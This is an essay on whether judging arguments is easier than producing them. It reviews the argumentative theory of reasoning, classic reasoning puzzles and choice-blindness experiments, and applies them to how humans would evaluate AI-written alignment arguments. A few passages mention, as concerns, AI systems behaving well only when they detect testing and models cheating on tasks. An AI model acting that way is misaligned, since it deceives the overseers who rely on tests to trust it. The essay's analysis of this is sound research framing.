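# Is it easier to judge an argument than to produce one? The argumentative theory of reasoning and its use for AI alignment

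## What it means for evaluation to be easier than production

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of the work is experimental, but some consists of arguments, such as the claim that a certain training method will produce a system that deceives its overseers, or that a certain set of tests is enough to trust a model with important work. AI systems may soon write alignment arguments that no person could have written, and someone will have to decide which of them to believe.

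Some plans rely on people to evaluate AI work. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a baseline method in which researchers read an AI system's work and judge it as they would a colleague's. He sees a difficulty with this, because people usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to get things right, and may lack that reason with an AI system. He also has in mind AI work at about the level of the best human experts. Work beyond that level would be harder to judge, because the judges would be assessing reasoning they could not have produced themselves.

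Such plans rest on the idea that evaluation is easier than generation, which the alignment researcher Jan Leike has defended. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning includes a related psychological claim, that people are lazy when they produce arguments and demanding when they evaluate other people's. But "easier" can mean several things, and evidence that evaluation is easier in one sense may not show that it is easier in another.

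### Strictness, discrimination and recognition

Strictness is how often an evaluator rejects arguments, good or bad. A manager who accepts her own first reason for a decision but rejects every reason a colleague offers is stricter with the colleague than with herself.

Discrimination is how much more often an evaluator accepts sound arguments than unsound ones. If the manager rejects her colleague's bad reasons and accepts the good ones, she discriminates well. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier describes people who evaluate others' arguments as both demanding, because they accept only arguments that are good enough, and objective, because they accept strong arguments even when these go against their own views.

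Recognition means correctly judging an argument that one could not have produced. A club chess player can play through a grandmaster's winning combination and see that it wins, even though he would never have found it in a game.

A judge can be strict without being able to tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose a journal editor receives fifty sound papers and fifty unsound ones every year. One year she accepts forty of each, and the next year ten of each. She has become much stricter, but in both years the papers she accepted were as likely to be unsound as the ones she rejected, so her acceptance was no evidence that a paper was sound. Similarly, a person who rejects every argument for a conclusion he dislikes is as strict as possible, but he hasn't distinguished the good arguments from the bad.

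Discrimination can likewise exist without recognition. A mathematics teacher marks homework with very few mistakes, but she can solve every problem on the sheet and compare answers. She cannot do this with a proof from current research in number theory. She may accept the proof because it looks like other proofs, or reject it because she cannot follow it, and her record with the homework is a poor predictor of which she will do. The same could happen to people who judge AI-written arguments. A trial run normally uses arguments whose quality somebody already knows, and a judge could do well on all of these and still fail on arguments that are beyond her ability.

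Experiments on recognition usually show people someone else's solution to a problem they did not solve. Those people might have solved it with another hour or a hint, and a few others in the same study usually did solve it. Ordinary puzzles therefore do not test the harder case of recognizing an argument that no human could have produced.

### Three puzzles

Three puzzles recur in this research. Each has a correct answer that takes a sentence or two to explain and a wrong answer that most people prefer.

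In the bat and ball problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people answer 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) used the problem in a short test and called such items easy in the sense that people readily understand the solution when someone explains it, though to reach it they often have to suppress a wrong answer that springs to mind.

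That wrong answer seems to come from subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, according to an experiment by Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick that Byrd summarises in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. *Adieu Bias* describes the same mistake in a version about a park with 140 people, where there are 100 more adults than children. People appear to solve 100 + *x* = 140 instead of 100 + 2*x* = 140. The mistake is also easier to make because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents, as *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* points out.

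Nearly everyone can do the arithmetic that exposes the common mistake in the bat-and-ball puzzle, in which the two cost $110 together and the bat costs $100 more than the ball. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* describes an experiment in which Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone thought they did. Another group had to work out the prices from the puzzle, and most answered $100 and $10. Three-quarters of the people who gave that answer then tried to argue that the prices did differ by $100.

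People also do not always accept a correct answer when they see it. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reports two more versions of the problem from the same research, with the total scaled up to $110. When Meyer and Frederick asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5, most still wrote $10. When they stated that the answer was $5 and asked people to enter the number 5, 23% still got it wrong. This is a reason not to assume that people will recognize a right answer when they see one. It is not quite a failure of recognition, though, because some of these people may have been careless or joking, and the researchers gave them no argument for the number.

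The Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966, uses four cards. Each has a number on one side and a colour on the other, and the visible faces are 3, 8, blue and red. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with an even number on one side is blue on the other. The answer is the 8 and the red card, because the rule is broken if the 8 has a colour other than blue on its other side or if the red card has an even number. Many people choose the blue card, but turning it over can't test the rule, which allows odd-numbered cards to be blue too. Wason's explanation was that people look for cards that would confirm the rule and overlook the red card, which could refute it.

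Fewer than one in ten of Wason's participants found the right pair. Most people do much better when the rule is a familiar social one, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. Some researchers also argue that people who fail the abstract version read "if" in its everyday sense rather than the logician's, which would make part of the failure a misunderstanding about language.

In the last puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The choices are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people choose "cannot be determined" because they haven't been told whether Linda is married, and they don't try both possibilities. University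 of Toronto Magazine reports that more than 80 per cent of people answer incorrectly.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave this puzzle to 215 people online. Only 19 answered yes and gave a correct reason. The researchers then showed a short argument for the right answer to the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer for the usual reason. Of these, 65 changed their minds, and 62 of those 65 could then justify the new answer properly. This is recognition in its weakened form, but the other 101 people kept the wrong answer after reading a sound argument.

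### Tasks with and without a demonstrable answer

All three puzzles are intellective tasks. The term comes from the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis, who used it for problems whose answer people can show to be correct within a shared system such as logic or arithmetic. A judgmental task is a question of evaluation or taste that has no such answer. Mercier gives the example of a couple choosing between an apartment in Soho and one in Brooklyn. They can give each other better and worse reasons about rent, space and commuting time, but no calculation will settle the choice for both of them.

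Psychologists place the two kinds of task at opposite ends of a spectrum of demonstrability, the degree to which someone with the right answer can show others that it is right. This depends partly on the people involved. Laughlin and Ellis require that the person with the answer also has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Some tasks fall in the middle of the spectrum. In one exercise, group members imagine they are astronauts stranded on the moon and choose which equipment to carry back to base. There is no proof that oxygen bottles should come before rope, so the experimenters score the choices against the opinions of experts on living in space.

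The categories are also coarse. *The Task Space*, a paper on research into teams, criticizes the term "intellective" for covering both a crossword and an algebraic equation, which call for quite different skills. A result about one intellective task may therefore not apply to another, let alone to questions outside the category.

### Checking and searching

In some formal problems, checking an answer takes less work than finding one. Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If she tries the primes in order, she will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a single multiplication. For a number two digits longer, there are roughly six times as many primes to try, while the multiplication is only a little longer. Similarly, filling in a sudoku may take an hour of trial and error, but to check the finished grid, one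 only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the grid matches the printed clues. In both cases the finished answer contains everything the checker needs, and she knows beforehand which steps to take and when she will be done.

An argument in prose doesn't come with such a list of steps. A premise may be false, a word may change its meaning halfway through, or the writer may have left out a case, and nothing in the text shows where the flaw is. The reader has to search for it, and finding nothing after an hour doesn't prove that the argument is sound. Similarly, a completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, but there is generally no equally short proof that a puzzle has no solution, and one has to rule out every way of filling it in. The claim that an argument has no flaw is like the claim that a sudoku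 has no solution. The claim that an argument does have a flaw is often easier to check, once a critic has pointed the flaw out.

The puzzles show how much this can vary even among short arguments. A person who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can test that answer without solving the puzzle, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. But evaluating the usual argument about Linda takes about as much insight as producing the correct one. Its premise, that nobody has told us whether she is married, is true. To see that "cannot be determined" does not follow, the reader has to suppose first that she is married and then that she is not, which is how the puzzle is solved.

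Writing an argument as a formal proof partly removes this difficulty, because every step then follows by a stated rule and a computer can check them all. But the author first has to state the premises and terms precisely enough for a formal language, and few arguments about whether an AI system is safe are anywhere near that precise. Even if the proof is valid, people still have to judge whether its premises describe the real system.

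### Conceptual alignment arguments

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. In some areas a single number measures progress, such as a model's error in predicting text. In the ordinary sciences, researchers rely on experiments and formal methods, which for him include both checking mathematics by hand and using theorem-proving software. He thinks humans have evaluated such work fairly well. He calls the rest conceptual research, where people rely mainly on thinking and arguing and can't look up the answer afterwards. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. He thinks humans have a weak record of evaluating work in these fields because disagreement is so widespread and lasts so long.

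Alignment research includes both empirical and conceptual work. Experiments that measure how often a model cheats on its tasks are empirical. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual work include accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, overall strategies, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They also include some early proposals for supervising very capable systems, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

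A conceptual alignment argument is an argument about whether an AI system is or will be safe that researchers cannot currently check by experiment or formal proof. For example, a system that can tell when people are testing it could behave well during tests whatever its aims, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave once it has real power. Researchers can measure whether a model can detect that it is being tested, but they cannot test how a more capable system would behave with real power without running the risk that it behaves badly.

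The words "at present" matter in this definition because Carlsmith counts research as conceptual only if no useful test is available before people have to decide whether to believe it. Researchers once had to rely almost wholly on argument to assess ideas about deceptive AI systems, but more capable models have since allowed them to test some of those ideas. Einstein's theory of relativity was theoretical, but it does not count as conceptual in this sense because it made predictions that others could check. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems that safely do alignment research at the level of top human experts without major conceptual advances. He assumes, however, that the whole path to safe superintelligence will require conceptual work.

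Conceptual alignment arguments do not fit neatly into either of the psychologists' categories. Whether a system will turn against its operators is a question of fact, unlike the choice of an apartment, which is partly a matter of taste. People may learn the answer too late. Yet even a person or machine that has the right answer cannot demonstrate it to others the way one can demonstrate that the ball costs 5 cents.

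## Why reasoning might be lazy in production and demanding in evaluation

Psychologists have mostly assumed that people reason to improve their own beliefs and decisions. Many experiments fit this assumption poorly. People who think alone about a question they already have a view on tend to collect support for that view, and often become more confident without becoming more accurate. Mercier and Sperber proposed in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, and they expanded the theory in a 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*.

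Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" to mean looking for reasons for a conclusion, or judging whether the reasons somebody has given support it. A man who sees his wife's face and concludes that she is angry has made an inference, but usually without reasoning, because he has no reasons in mind. Reasoning still depends on intuition, because at each step of an argument a person either sees that the conclusion follows or doesn't.

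### How an argument can replace trust

The evolutionary case begins with communication in general. Speakers can gain by misleading listeners, but if they did so too often, people would stop listening and speaking would be pointless. A few messages prove themselves, such as "I am not mute", but most do not. Listeners therefore need what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. They consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already believe.

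A listener who relied on these two checks alone would reject many true and useful messages. In one of Mercier's examples, Sarah plans to take subway line A. If Martin only tells her to take line B, she may well ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans. She still has to take his word about the breakdown, but she no longer has to trust his judgement about routes. An argument starts from premises that the listener believes or will accept on trust, and shows her that accepting the conclusion is more coherent than rejecting it.

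On average, arguing helps speakers get more of their messages across and helps listeners learn things they would otherwise have dismissed. Mercier and Sperber think this led to a kind of arms race, in which speakers got better at making a message look coherent and listeners got better at telling whether it was. They grant that speakers can abuse arguments, for instance by making ones their audience can't follow.

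### What speakers and listeners stand to gain

A speaker who wants to convince someone has little use for arguments against his own position. We would therefore expect him to look mainly for reasons that support it and for flaws in opposing arguments. Psychologists call this tendency myside bias or confirmation bias.

A speaker can also be lazy about a first argument. When Martin tells Sarah that the Brooklyn apartment would shorten his commute, she can answer that it would lengthen hers, and he can then point out that she goes to work only twice a week. His argument would have been stronger if he had dealt with her commute at the start, but she might equally have said that she has had the longer journey for years, or that the new route passes through a bad part of town. As Mercier points out, it takes less effort to wait and answer the objections she actually makes. In *Replies to Critics*,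 part of a 2019 exchange about the book, Mercier and Sperber add that if an easy argument persuades its audience, the speaker has no reason to find a better one.

The listener's interests differ from the speaker's. She loses if she accepts a bad argument, but she also loses if she rejects a good one, because she misses something worth knowing. The theory therefore predicts that listeners will be strict and will also tell good arguments from bad ones.

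The two halves of the prediction depend on each other. Mercier and Sperber describe myside bias as an efficient division of labour. If each member of a group argues for a different solution, the group hears the best case for each without any one member having to examine every solution. This works only if members can put the bias aside when they listen. If they were as biased in evaluation as in production, each would defend their own solution.

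As evidence that listeners can do this, Mercier and Sperber cite a 1979 experiment in which Petty and Cacioppo gave students arguments for a compulsory final-year exam. Some students heard strong arguments, such as data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one. Others heard weak ones, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students have to. Among students whom the exam would affect, the strong arguments were much more persuasive than the weak ones. James Uleman and colleagues called this evidence circular, because the researchers had chosen the arguments by testing beforehand which ones people found convincing. Mercier and Sperber replied that the strong arguments really did support the conclusion better. That seems right for these examples, but it means the experiment tested only whether students could distinguish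 between arguments whose quality was fairly obvious.

### Conflict and dialogue

If people reason best when they evaluate other people's arguments, the results of their reasoning should depend on how often they do this. Mercier names two factors, dialogue and conflict between views. Dialogue exposes people to other people's arguments, and conflict makes them examine those arguments closely. He combines the two factors in a table of six situations, summarised here.

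| Situation | Little or no conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | Mostly production. People find support for the view they hold and accept it even if it is weak. | Mostly production. People find reasons for each option, and the option with the most available reasons wins. |
| Receiving an argument without discussion | Mostly production. People think of counterarguments, and the argument fails or backfires. | Mostly evaluation. People move towards the argument's conclusion. |
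| Discussion | Mostly production. Arguments for the shared view pile up with little scrutiny. | Mostly evaluation. The best-defended view, usually the best available, gains influence. |

The top row covers most people's first attempt at the bat and ball problem. They think of 10 cents, look for reasons to believe it and accept the ones they find, which cannot be sound because the answer is wrong. Someone torn between two options at least looks for reasons on both sides, but may then pick the option that is easier to justify. Mercier gives the example of shoppers comparing electronic products at the same price. They often buy a more complicated product that is less satisfying to use, because they find it hard to justify choosing one with fewer features.

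In the middle row, "little conflict" also covers arguments against a person's firm opinion that are too weak to unsettle it. Suppose Martin texts Sarah his point about the commute and then cannot reply. She thinks of several objections, nobody answers them, and she may end up surer of Soho than before. If the argument is stronger or her opinion weaker, she should change her mind even without a discussion.

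Groups that agree from the start tend to polarize, meaning their members come to hold the shared view more strongly or in a more extreme form. But people who share a goal can still argue usefully about how to reach it. Mercier and Sperber mention twelve Quakers who campaigned against slavery in Britain. The Quakers could have talked each other into demanding immediate emancipation, which was unrealistic at the time. Instead they settled on ending the slave trade, possibly because they disagreed about the best means.

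Reasoning should work best in the last cell. This cell covers the groups in which one member with the right answer to a logic puzzle nearly always persuades the rest, a pattern known as "truth wins". Mercier also writes that written messages in favour of flu vaccination are largely ineffective, while discussions with experts significantly increase support for it.

The middle row, which includes someone judging a written argument alone, is the hardest to test. If a reader rejects an argument, she may have evaluated it fairly and found it too weak to outweigh her other beliefs, or she may never have evaluated it fairly. Mercier prefers the first explanation. He thinks readers judge the argument objectively and then produce counterarguments that nobody answers. His evidence is that people evaluate arguments well in other settings, and that they change their minds much more often when someone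 can reply to their objections. But he also lists as an open question whether prior beliefs or trust in the source bias the initial evaluation.

### The conditions for good evaluation

Two of the theory's conditions, disagreement and back and forth, follow directly from the table. Mercier adds that the participants must share some incentive, even if only that they would all benefit from more accurate beliefs, because otherwise they have no reason to argue constructively. An AI system's arguments about its own safety may not meet this condition, since the system's aims are part of what its readers are trying to find out.

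Disagreement can also make people worse at evaluating arguments. Mercier and Sperber write that people with an opinion to defend set out from the start to rebut opposing arguments. They say people evaluate well when they have no particular view to push and care more about the truth than about winning. So, on their theory, a listener must disagree enough to look for flaws, but not be so committed to her view that she accepts any flaw she can find. Neither the article nor the review gives a way to measure this balance in advance.

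### Why greater ability does not follow

This derivation does not imply that listeners are more able than speakers. As Mercier and Sperber note, the same people fill both roles. They look harder for flaws when listening than when speaking.

An experiment with the Wason selection task illustrates this. Dawson and colleagues asked people to test rules of the form "all members of group A are Y", where Y was a positive or negative stereotype. Participants who belonged to the group and faced a negative stereotype had a strong motive to refute the rule, and more than half of their answers were correct. According to Mercier and Sperber, fewer than 20% of answers were correct in every other condition. The motive helped a great deal, but only because these people could already see which cards could refute the rule.

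The theory allows that people can recognize some good arguments they could not have produced. A student can follow a mathematical proof that she would never have found. According to Mercier and Sperber, she must already be capable of every inference in the proof, and only the way they are combined to reach the conclusion is new to her. A club chess player following a grandmaster's combination is in the same position. But if the student can't grasp one of the steps, being demanding doesn't help her tell a valid proof from a faulty one, since she may reject both.

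Mercier describes a similar limit in the classroom. Students working on a problem together sometimes reach a solution none of them would have found alone, but someone must first have taught them the concepts it requires. Discussion mostly spreads and combines what individual students have already seen.

Even an argument made of simple steps can fail to convince people. In the horse-trading problem, a man buys a horse for, say, $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. He makes $10 twice, so $20 in all, but some people subtract $10 because he paid more to get the horse back than he had sold it for. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found that people who had given a wrong answer did not change their minds when shown the correct solution, unless the explanation dealt with the source of their mistake. Mercier and Sperber reply that their prediction concerns group discussion,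 which this experiment did not include, and that their approach does not predict which presentation will convince such people. The reply is fair, but it means the theory predicts little about when a lone reader will recognize a correct argument.

### Dual-process theories

The main alternative to the argumentative theory is a family of theories that divide thinking into fast, automatic intuition (system 1) and slow, deliberate reasoning (system 2). In the usual version, system 2 exists to correct the mistakes of system 1. People still make mistakes because correction takes effort and they can hold only so much in mind at once.

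Mercier and Sperber object that limited mental capacity cannot explain why people so easily find flaws in claims they dislike. When the conclusion of a logic problem is absurd, such as "All fish are trout", people try to show that it does not follow. They do better than when the conclusion is believable, even though the problem is no easier and they spend no longer on it.

Other psychologists used response times to argue against the theory. Edward Stupple and Linden Ball pointed out that people take longest over arguments that are invalid but have believable conclusions. People who only wanted support for their beliefs should finish these quickly, because support is easy to find. Some people therefore seem to resist belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, regardless of its logic. Wim De Neys added that even people who give the wrong answer slow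 down when logic and belief conflict. Mercier and Sperber answered that participants try to be logical because the experimenters tell them to, and that most fail anyway. If so, instructions can get people to examine a conclusion they like even when nobody is arguing against it, though not reliably.

Jonathan Evans, who with Wason proposed the first dual-process theory of reasoning, accepted that reasoning might have evolved for argument, but suggested that people later came to use it to think about the future and solve new problems, which more intelligent people do better. Mercier and Sperber don't rule this out, but they think argument remains the main function because it explains reasoning's apparent failings. They also concede that most of their predictions can be derived from other theories. People could be lazy when producing arguments and demanding when evaluating them even if reasoning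 didn't evolve for argument.

### Are listeners really good judges?

Several critics asked how truth could win among people who reason to persuade. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran argued that if persuasion were the aim, discussion should make people quicker to defend what they already believe, not more willing to change their minds. Mercier and Sperber called this a misunderstanding and took some of the blame. In their theory, reasoning serves both to persuade and to evaluate, but in their article they had written more about persuasion because researchers had studied it more.

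John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky's objection bears more directly on recognition. They argued that people who produce invalid arguments will also fail to tell valid arguments from invalid ones when listening. They cited a study of children discussing science problems that were commonly misunderstood, in which confident children with wrong answers persuaded classmates who reasoned better. Mercier and Sperber replied that the best available arguments sometimes support a false conclusion. Geologists in the early twentieth century rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which Mercier and Sperber attribute to the state of knowledge at the time, not to poor reasoning. Their explanation implies that good evaluators can reject a true theory when they lack the knowledge to see why it is true. On questions without a provable answer, Mercier and Sperber expect good arguments to win, but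 they say this is not always enough for the truth to win.

Maralee Harrell and Christopher Wolfe disputed that untrained people are good at evaluating arguments. Wolfe cited experiments by Anne Britt and colleagues in which 37% of college students failed to reject unsupported arguments, and only about 35% could identify an argument's main claims and reasons. According to Mercier and Sperber, most such studies test knowledge about arguments, which a skilled arguer can lack, just as a fluent speaker may not know what a verb is. This explains why students might struggle to label claims and reasons, but it explains less well why they would fail to reject an unsupported argument. Mercier and Sperber also exclude understanding long written arguments, which make up much of alignment research, from the basic skill they expect people to have.

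Some critics thought that people argue for social reasons. Jean-Louis Dessalles proposed that they do it to show off their ability to detect lies, and David Pietraszewski proposed that they do it partly to show whose side they are on. If Pietraszewski is right, listeners should care as much about who is arguing as about what the person says. Mercier and Sperber answered Dessalles that people usually give the first passable argument that occurs to them, which is a poor way to impress listeners. On whether the source matters, they later cited an experiment in which people evaluated equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources. The source did not seem to affect their evaluations, a result that Mercier and Sperber call preliminary.

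*Mercier and Sperber's Argumentative Theory of Reasoning* (Santibáñez Yáñez, 2012) raises an objection from argumentation studies. If speakers make little effort and audiences often accept merely decent arguments, it is unclear how reasoning serves the truth. Mercier and Sperber's account of feedback offers a partial answer, because an audience that objects forces the speaker to improve the argument. But the speaker improves it only as much as the audience requires, so flaws the audience cannot see go unchallenged. Santibáñez Yáñez also found the theory's relation to the two systems confusing, since it treats reasoning as deliberate yet bases it on intuition. Mercier and Sperber have since written that they do not share the division into two systems.

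### Authorship or agreement

People may be lenient with their own arguments only because they agree with the conclusions. If so, they should be just as lenient with a stranger's argument for the same conclusion. Some of the theory's own evidence fits this explanation. In a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used almost identical methods but reached opposite results. The participants had written neither study, yet each side rated the one that contradicted its view as much worse conducted.

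Mercier and Sperber say that these participants were mostly producing arguments for or against the studies, even though the experimenters had asked for an evaluation. On their account, people try to confirm a conclusion if they reached it themselves or agree with it, and try to refute it if they disagree. A reader who hopes that an AI system is safe might therefore judge an argument for its safety leniently, even if someone else wrote it.

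To test whether authorship itself matters, an experimenter would have to change who seems to have written an argument without changing whether the reader agrees with it. This is difficult because people nearly always agree with the arguments they have just given. One experiment partly separated authorship from agreement by showing people their own arguments disguised as someone else's.

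## Experiments in which people judge their own arguments as someone else's

The disguise relied on a trick that psychologists had first used with photographs. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had not chosen. Participants objected in only 13% of these trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In most of the others, they seemed to accept the photograph as their choice and gave reasons for it. Psychologists call this choice blindness and have since reported it for smells, moral opinions and financial decisions.

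Johansson later worked with Emmanuel Trouche, Lars Hall and Hugo Mercier to apply the trick to arguments. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche et al., 2016), participants judged an argument that they had written a few minutes earlier but that was presented as a stranger's. This removed the possibility that people reject more of other people's arguments simply because those arguments are worse. "Selective laziness" is the tendency to scrutinise one's own arguments less than those of others, especially others one disagrees with.

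### How the swap worked

In Experiment 1, 237 Americans recruited online solved five syllogisms, each with one premise left unstated. NHPR's *The Selective Laziness Of Human Reasoning* (2016), by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, gives the example of a fruit and vegetable shop that sells apples, among other things, and none of its apples are organic. The correct answer is that some of the fruits are not organic, given the unstated premise that apples are fruits. It does not follow that none of the fruits are organic, because the shop may sell organic pears. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote an explanation.

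The participants then saw all five problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument attributed to another participant. They could change their answers. On four of the problems, the reminder was accurate and the researchers had written the argument attributed to the other participant.

On the remaining problem, the researchers gave people a false reminder of their answer. They told everyone who had answered wrongly that they had given the right answer, and everyone who had answered correctly that they had given the most common wrong one. For example, a woman who had answered that none of the fruits were organic would read that she had answered "some of the fruits are not organic", and that someone else had answered "none" and given the explanation she had written.

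At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked whether participants had noticed it. In Experiment 1, 53% said they had. The main results cover the 108 participants who remained after excluding these people and three others who had switched to a third answer.

Experiment 2, with 174 new participants, added a stage at the beginning in which people gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. They then saw the problem again, wrote an argument for their answer and could change the answer. The same swap as before followed. This time 46% said they had noticed it, and the main results cover 86 people.

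### What people did with their own arguments

Participants who missed the swap rejected their own argument, and so kept the answer they believed they had given, 56% of the time in Experiment 1 and 58% in Experiment 2. They rejected arguments for invalid answers more often than arguments for valid ones.

| Experiment | Participant's real answer | Accepted own argument | Rejected own argument | Share rejected |
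|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valid (44 people) | 26 | 18 | 41% |
| 1 | Invalid (64 people) | 22 | 42 | 66% |
| 2 | Valid (37 people) | 21 | 16 | 43% |
| 2 | Invalid (49 people) | 15 | 34 | 69% |

The overall rejection rates tend to overstate how strict people were. Everyone had accepted the argument when they wrote it, so any later rejection counts as greater strictness, even if the person was guessing. The difference between the rejection rates for valid and invalid arguments is more informative, because a person who guessed would reject both kinds equally often. That difference was about 25 percentage points in both experiments, and in each one a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

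The added stage in Experiment 2 allows a comparison between producing arguments and judging them. Going by the published percentages, 46 of the 86 people who missed the swap had started with the valid answer and 40 with an invalid one. While writing their arguments, 11 of the 46 abandoned the valid answer. Eight of the 40 abandoned their invalid answer, but only two moved to the valid one. Having to give reasons therefore reduced the group's correct answers from 46 to 37. They changed 24% of their valid answers and 20% of their invalid ones, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart at this stage. A few minutes later, when they thought the arguments were someone else's, the same people showed some ability to tell valid answers from invalid ones.

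### How much discrimination is that?

Psychologists often measure discrimination with the sensitivity index, *d′*. The index assumes that arguments vary in how convincing they seem, and that a judge accepts any argument that seems convincing enough to pass some threshold. Valid arguments form one bell curve and invalid arguments another, and *d′* is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. A stricter judge has a higher threshold, but the threshold does not affect this distance, so *d′* measures discrimination separately from strictness.

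In Experiment 1, participants accepted 26 of 44 arguments for valid answers (59%) and 22 of 64 arguments for invalid answers (34%). Assuming a normal distribution, the average valid argument was 0.23 standard deviations above the threshold for acceptance, and the average invalid argument was 0.40 below it. The distance between the two averages, *d′*, is about 0.63. The counts from Experiment 2 give a *d′* of 0.68.

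A judge who cannot tell valid arguments from invalid ones has a *d′* of zero. Someone with a *d′* of 0.63 or 0.68 who was shown one valid and one invalid argument side by side would pick the valid one about two times in three. For comparison, Grassi and colleagues asked people who had been through a choice-blindness experiment to pick out the pairs of photographs that had been swapped, and the participants' average *d′* was 2.7. Both estimates for arguments are imprecise because so few people took part, with approximate 95% intervals of 0.1 to 1.1 in Experiment 1 and 0.1 to 1.2 in Experiment 2.

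At this level of discrimination, acceptance is only modest evidence that an argument is good. In Experiment 1, 44 of the 108 arguments that participants evaluated (41%) supported valid answers, compared with 26 of the 48 they accepted (54%). In Experiment 2, the share rose from 43% of the arguments evaluated to 58% of those accepted. Someone who believed every argument these participants accepted would have been wrong nearly half the time.

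Participants may have told good arguments from bad somewhat better than the figure suggests, because the researchers classed each argument by its answer. Some participants presumably reached the valid answer by bad reasoning, and anyone who later rejected that reasoning judged it well but was counted as making a mistake.

### Why the rise in correct answers is weak evidence

Lombrozo described the results as an overall improvement in performance, with accuracy rising from about 40% to about 60% after people evaluated their own arguments, disguised as someone else's. Trouche and colleagues report a rise from 41% to 62% in Experiment 1 (their counts give 68 of 108, or 63%) and from 43% to 64% in Experiment 2. Much of this apparently large benefit from evaluation comes from the design of the experiments.

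The 64 people in Experiment 1 who had been wrong were all told that they had given the right answer. If every participant had ignored the other argument and kept the answer shown as their own, those 64 would have finished with the right answer and the other 44 with a wrong one, so the group would have scored 59% without evaluating any arguments. The same policy would have scored 57% in Experiment 2. Actual participants did only slightly better. In Experiment 1, accepting an argument moved 26 people from a wrong answer to the right one and 22 from the right answer to a wrong one, a net gain of four.

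Participants did not keep every answer. If they had rejected 56% of the arguments at random, they would have scored 51%. By this estimate, about ten points of the rise in Experiment 1 came from the design and the other twelve from participants telling good arguments from bad, an ability that the gap between valid and invalid arguments measures more directly.

The design could also partly explain that gap. At the evaluation stage, everyone saw two answers, one of which was always correct. Someone who read that she had answered "some of the fruits are not organic" might have recognized that this was right without paying much attention to the argument for "none". When the same people wrote their own arguments, they had five answers to consider. Part of their better judgement at the end may therefore have come from being shown the correct answer rather than from thinking the argument was someone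 else's.

Experiment 2 rules out one simpler explanation, that people improve when they see a problem again. The average score was 2.9 out of five for the quick answers and still 2.9 after people had gone back over the problems and written their arguments. But the experiment has no condition in which people see their own argument, correctly labelled as theirs, next to the alternative answer. If they judged it just as well in that condition, the disguise would not be what had helped them.

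### The people who noticed

Excluding the people who noticed the swap raises another problem, because those with the right answer were more likely to notice it. In Experiment 1, 64% of those with the right answer noticed, against 41% of those with a wrong one. In Experiment 2 the figures were 61% and 30%. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suggested that some of those who remained had taken little notice of the puzzles or their own answers.

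Experiment 2 offers some support for this. Of the 23 participants who changed their quick answer while writing an argument for it, 19 were among the 86 who missed the swap and only four were among the 78 or so who noticed it. So the people who missed the swap seem to have been less settled in their answers. However, inattention explains why people rejected their own arguments better than it explains how they told good arguments from bad. A person who barely reads an argument should reject good and bad ones at about the same rate. Yet on most of the problems without a swap, both the people who noticed the swap and those who missed it rejected more arguments for invalid answers than for valid ones.

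Conversely, some people who said they had noticed nothing may have noticed the swap. Grassi and colleagues tested this with 41 people who each chose between pairs of photographs 30 times, with eight of the choices swapped. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but afterwards correctly picked out 84%. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened when a swapped picture appeared, whether or not they objected.

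This seriously challenges choice blindness in general, but it is a milder challenge to the argument experiments, because the researchers explained the trick and asked everyone directly whether they had noticed it, rather than relying on people to object. They excluded anyone who said they had noticed, even though only about a third of those people in Experiment 1 could say which problem had been swapped. In Experiment 2 they also assured half the participants beforehand that their answer would not affect their pay. This made little difference, as 48% of that half reported the swap, compared with 44% of the others.

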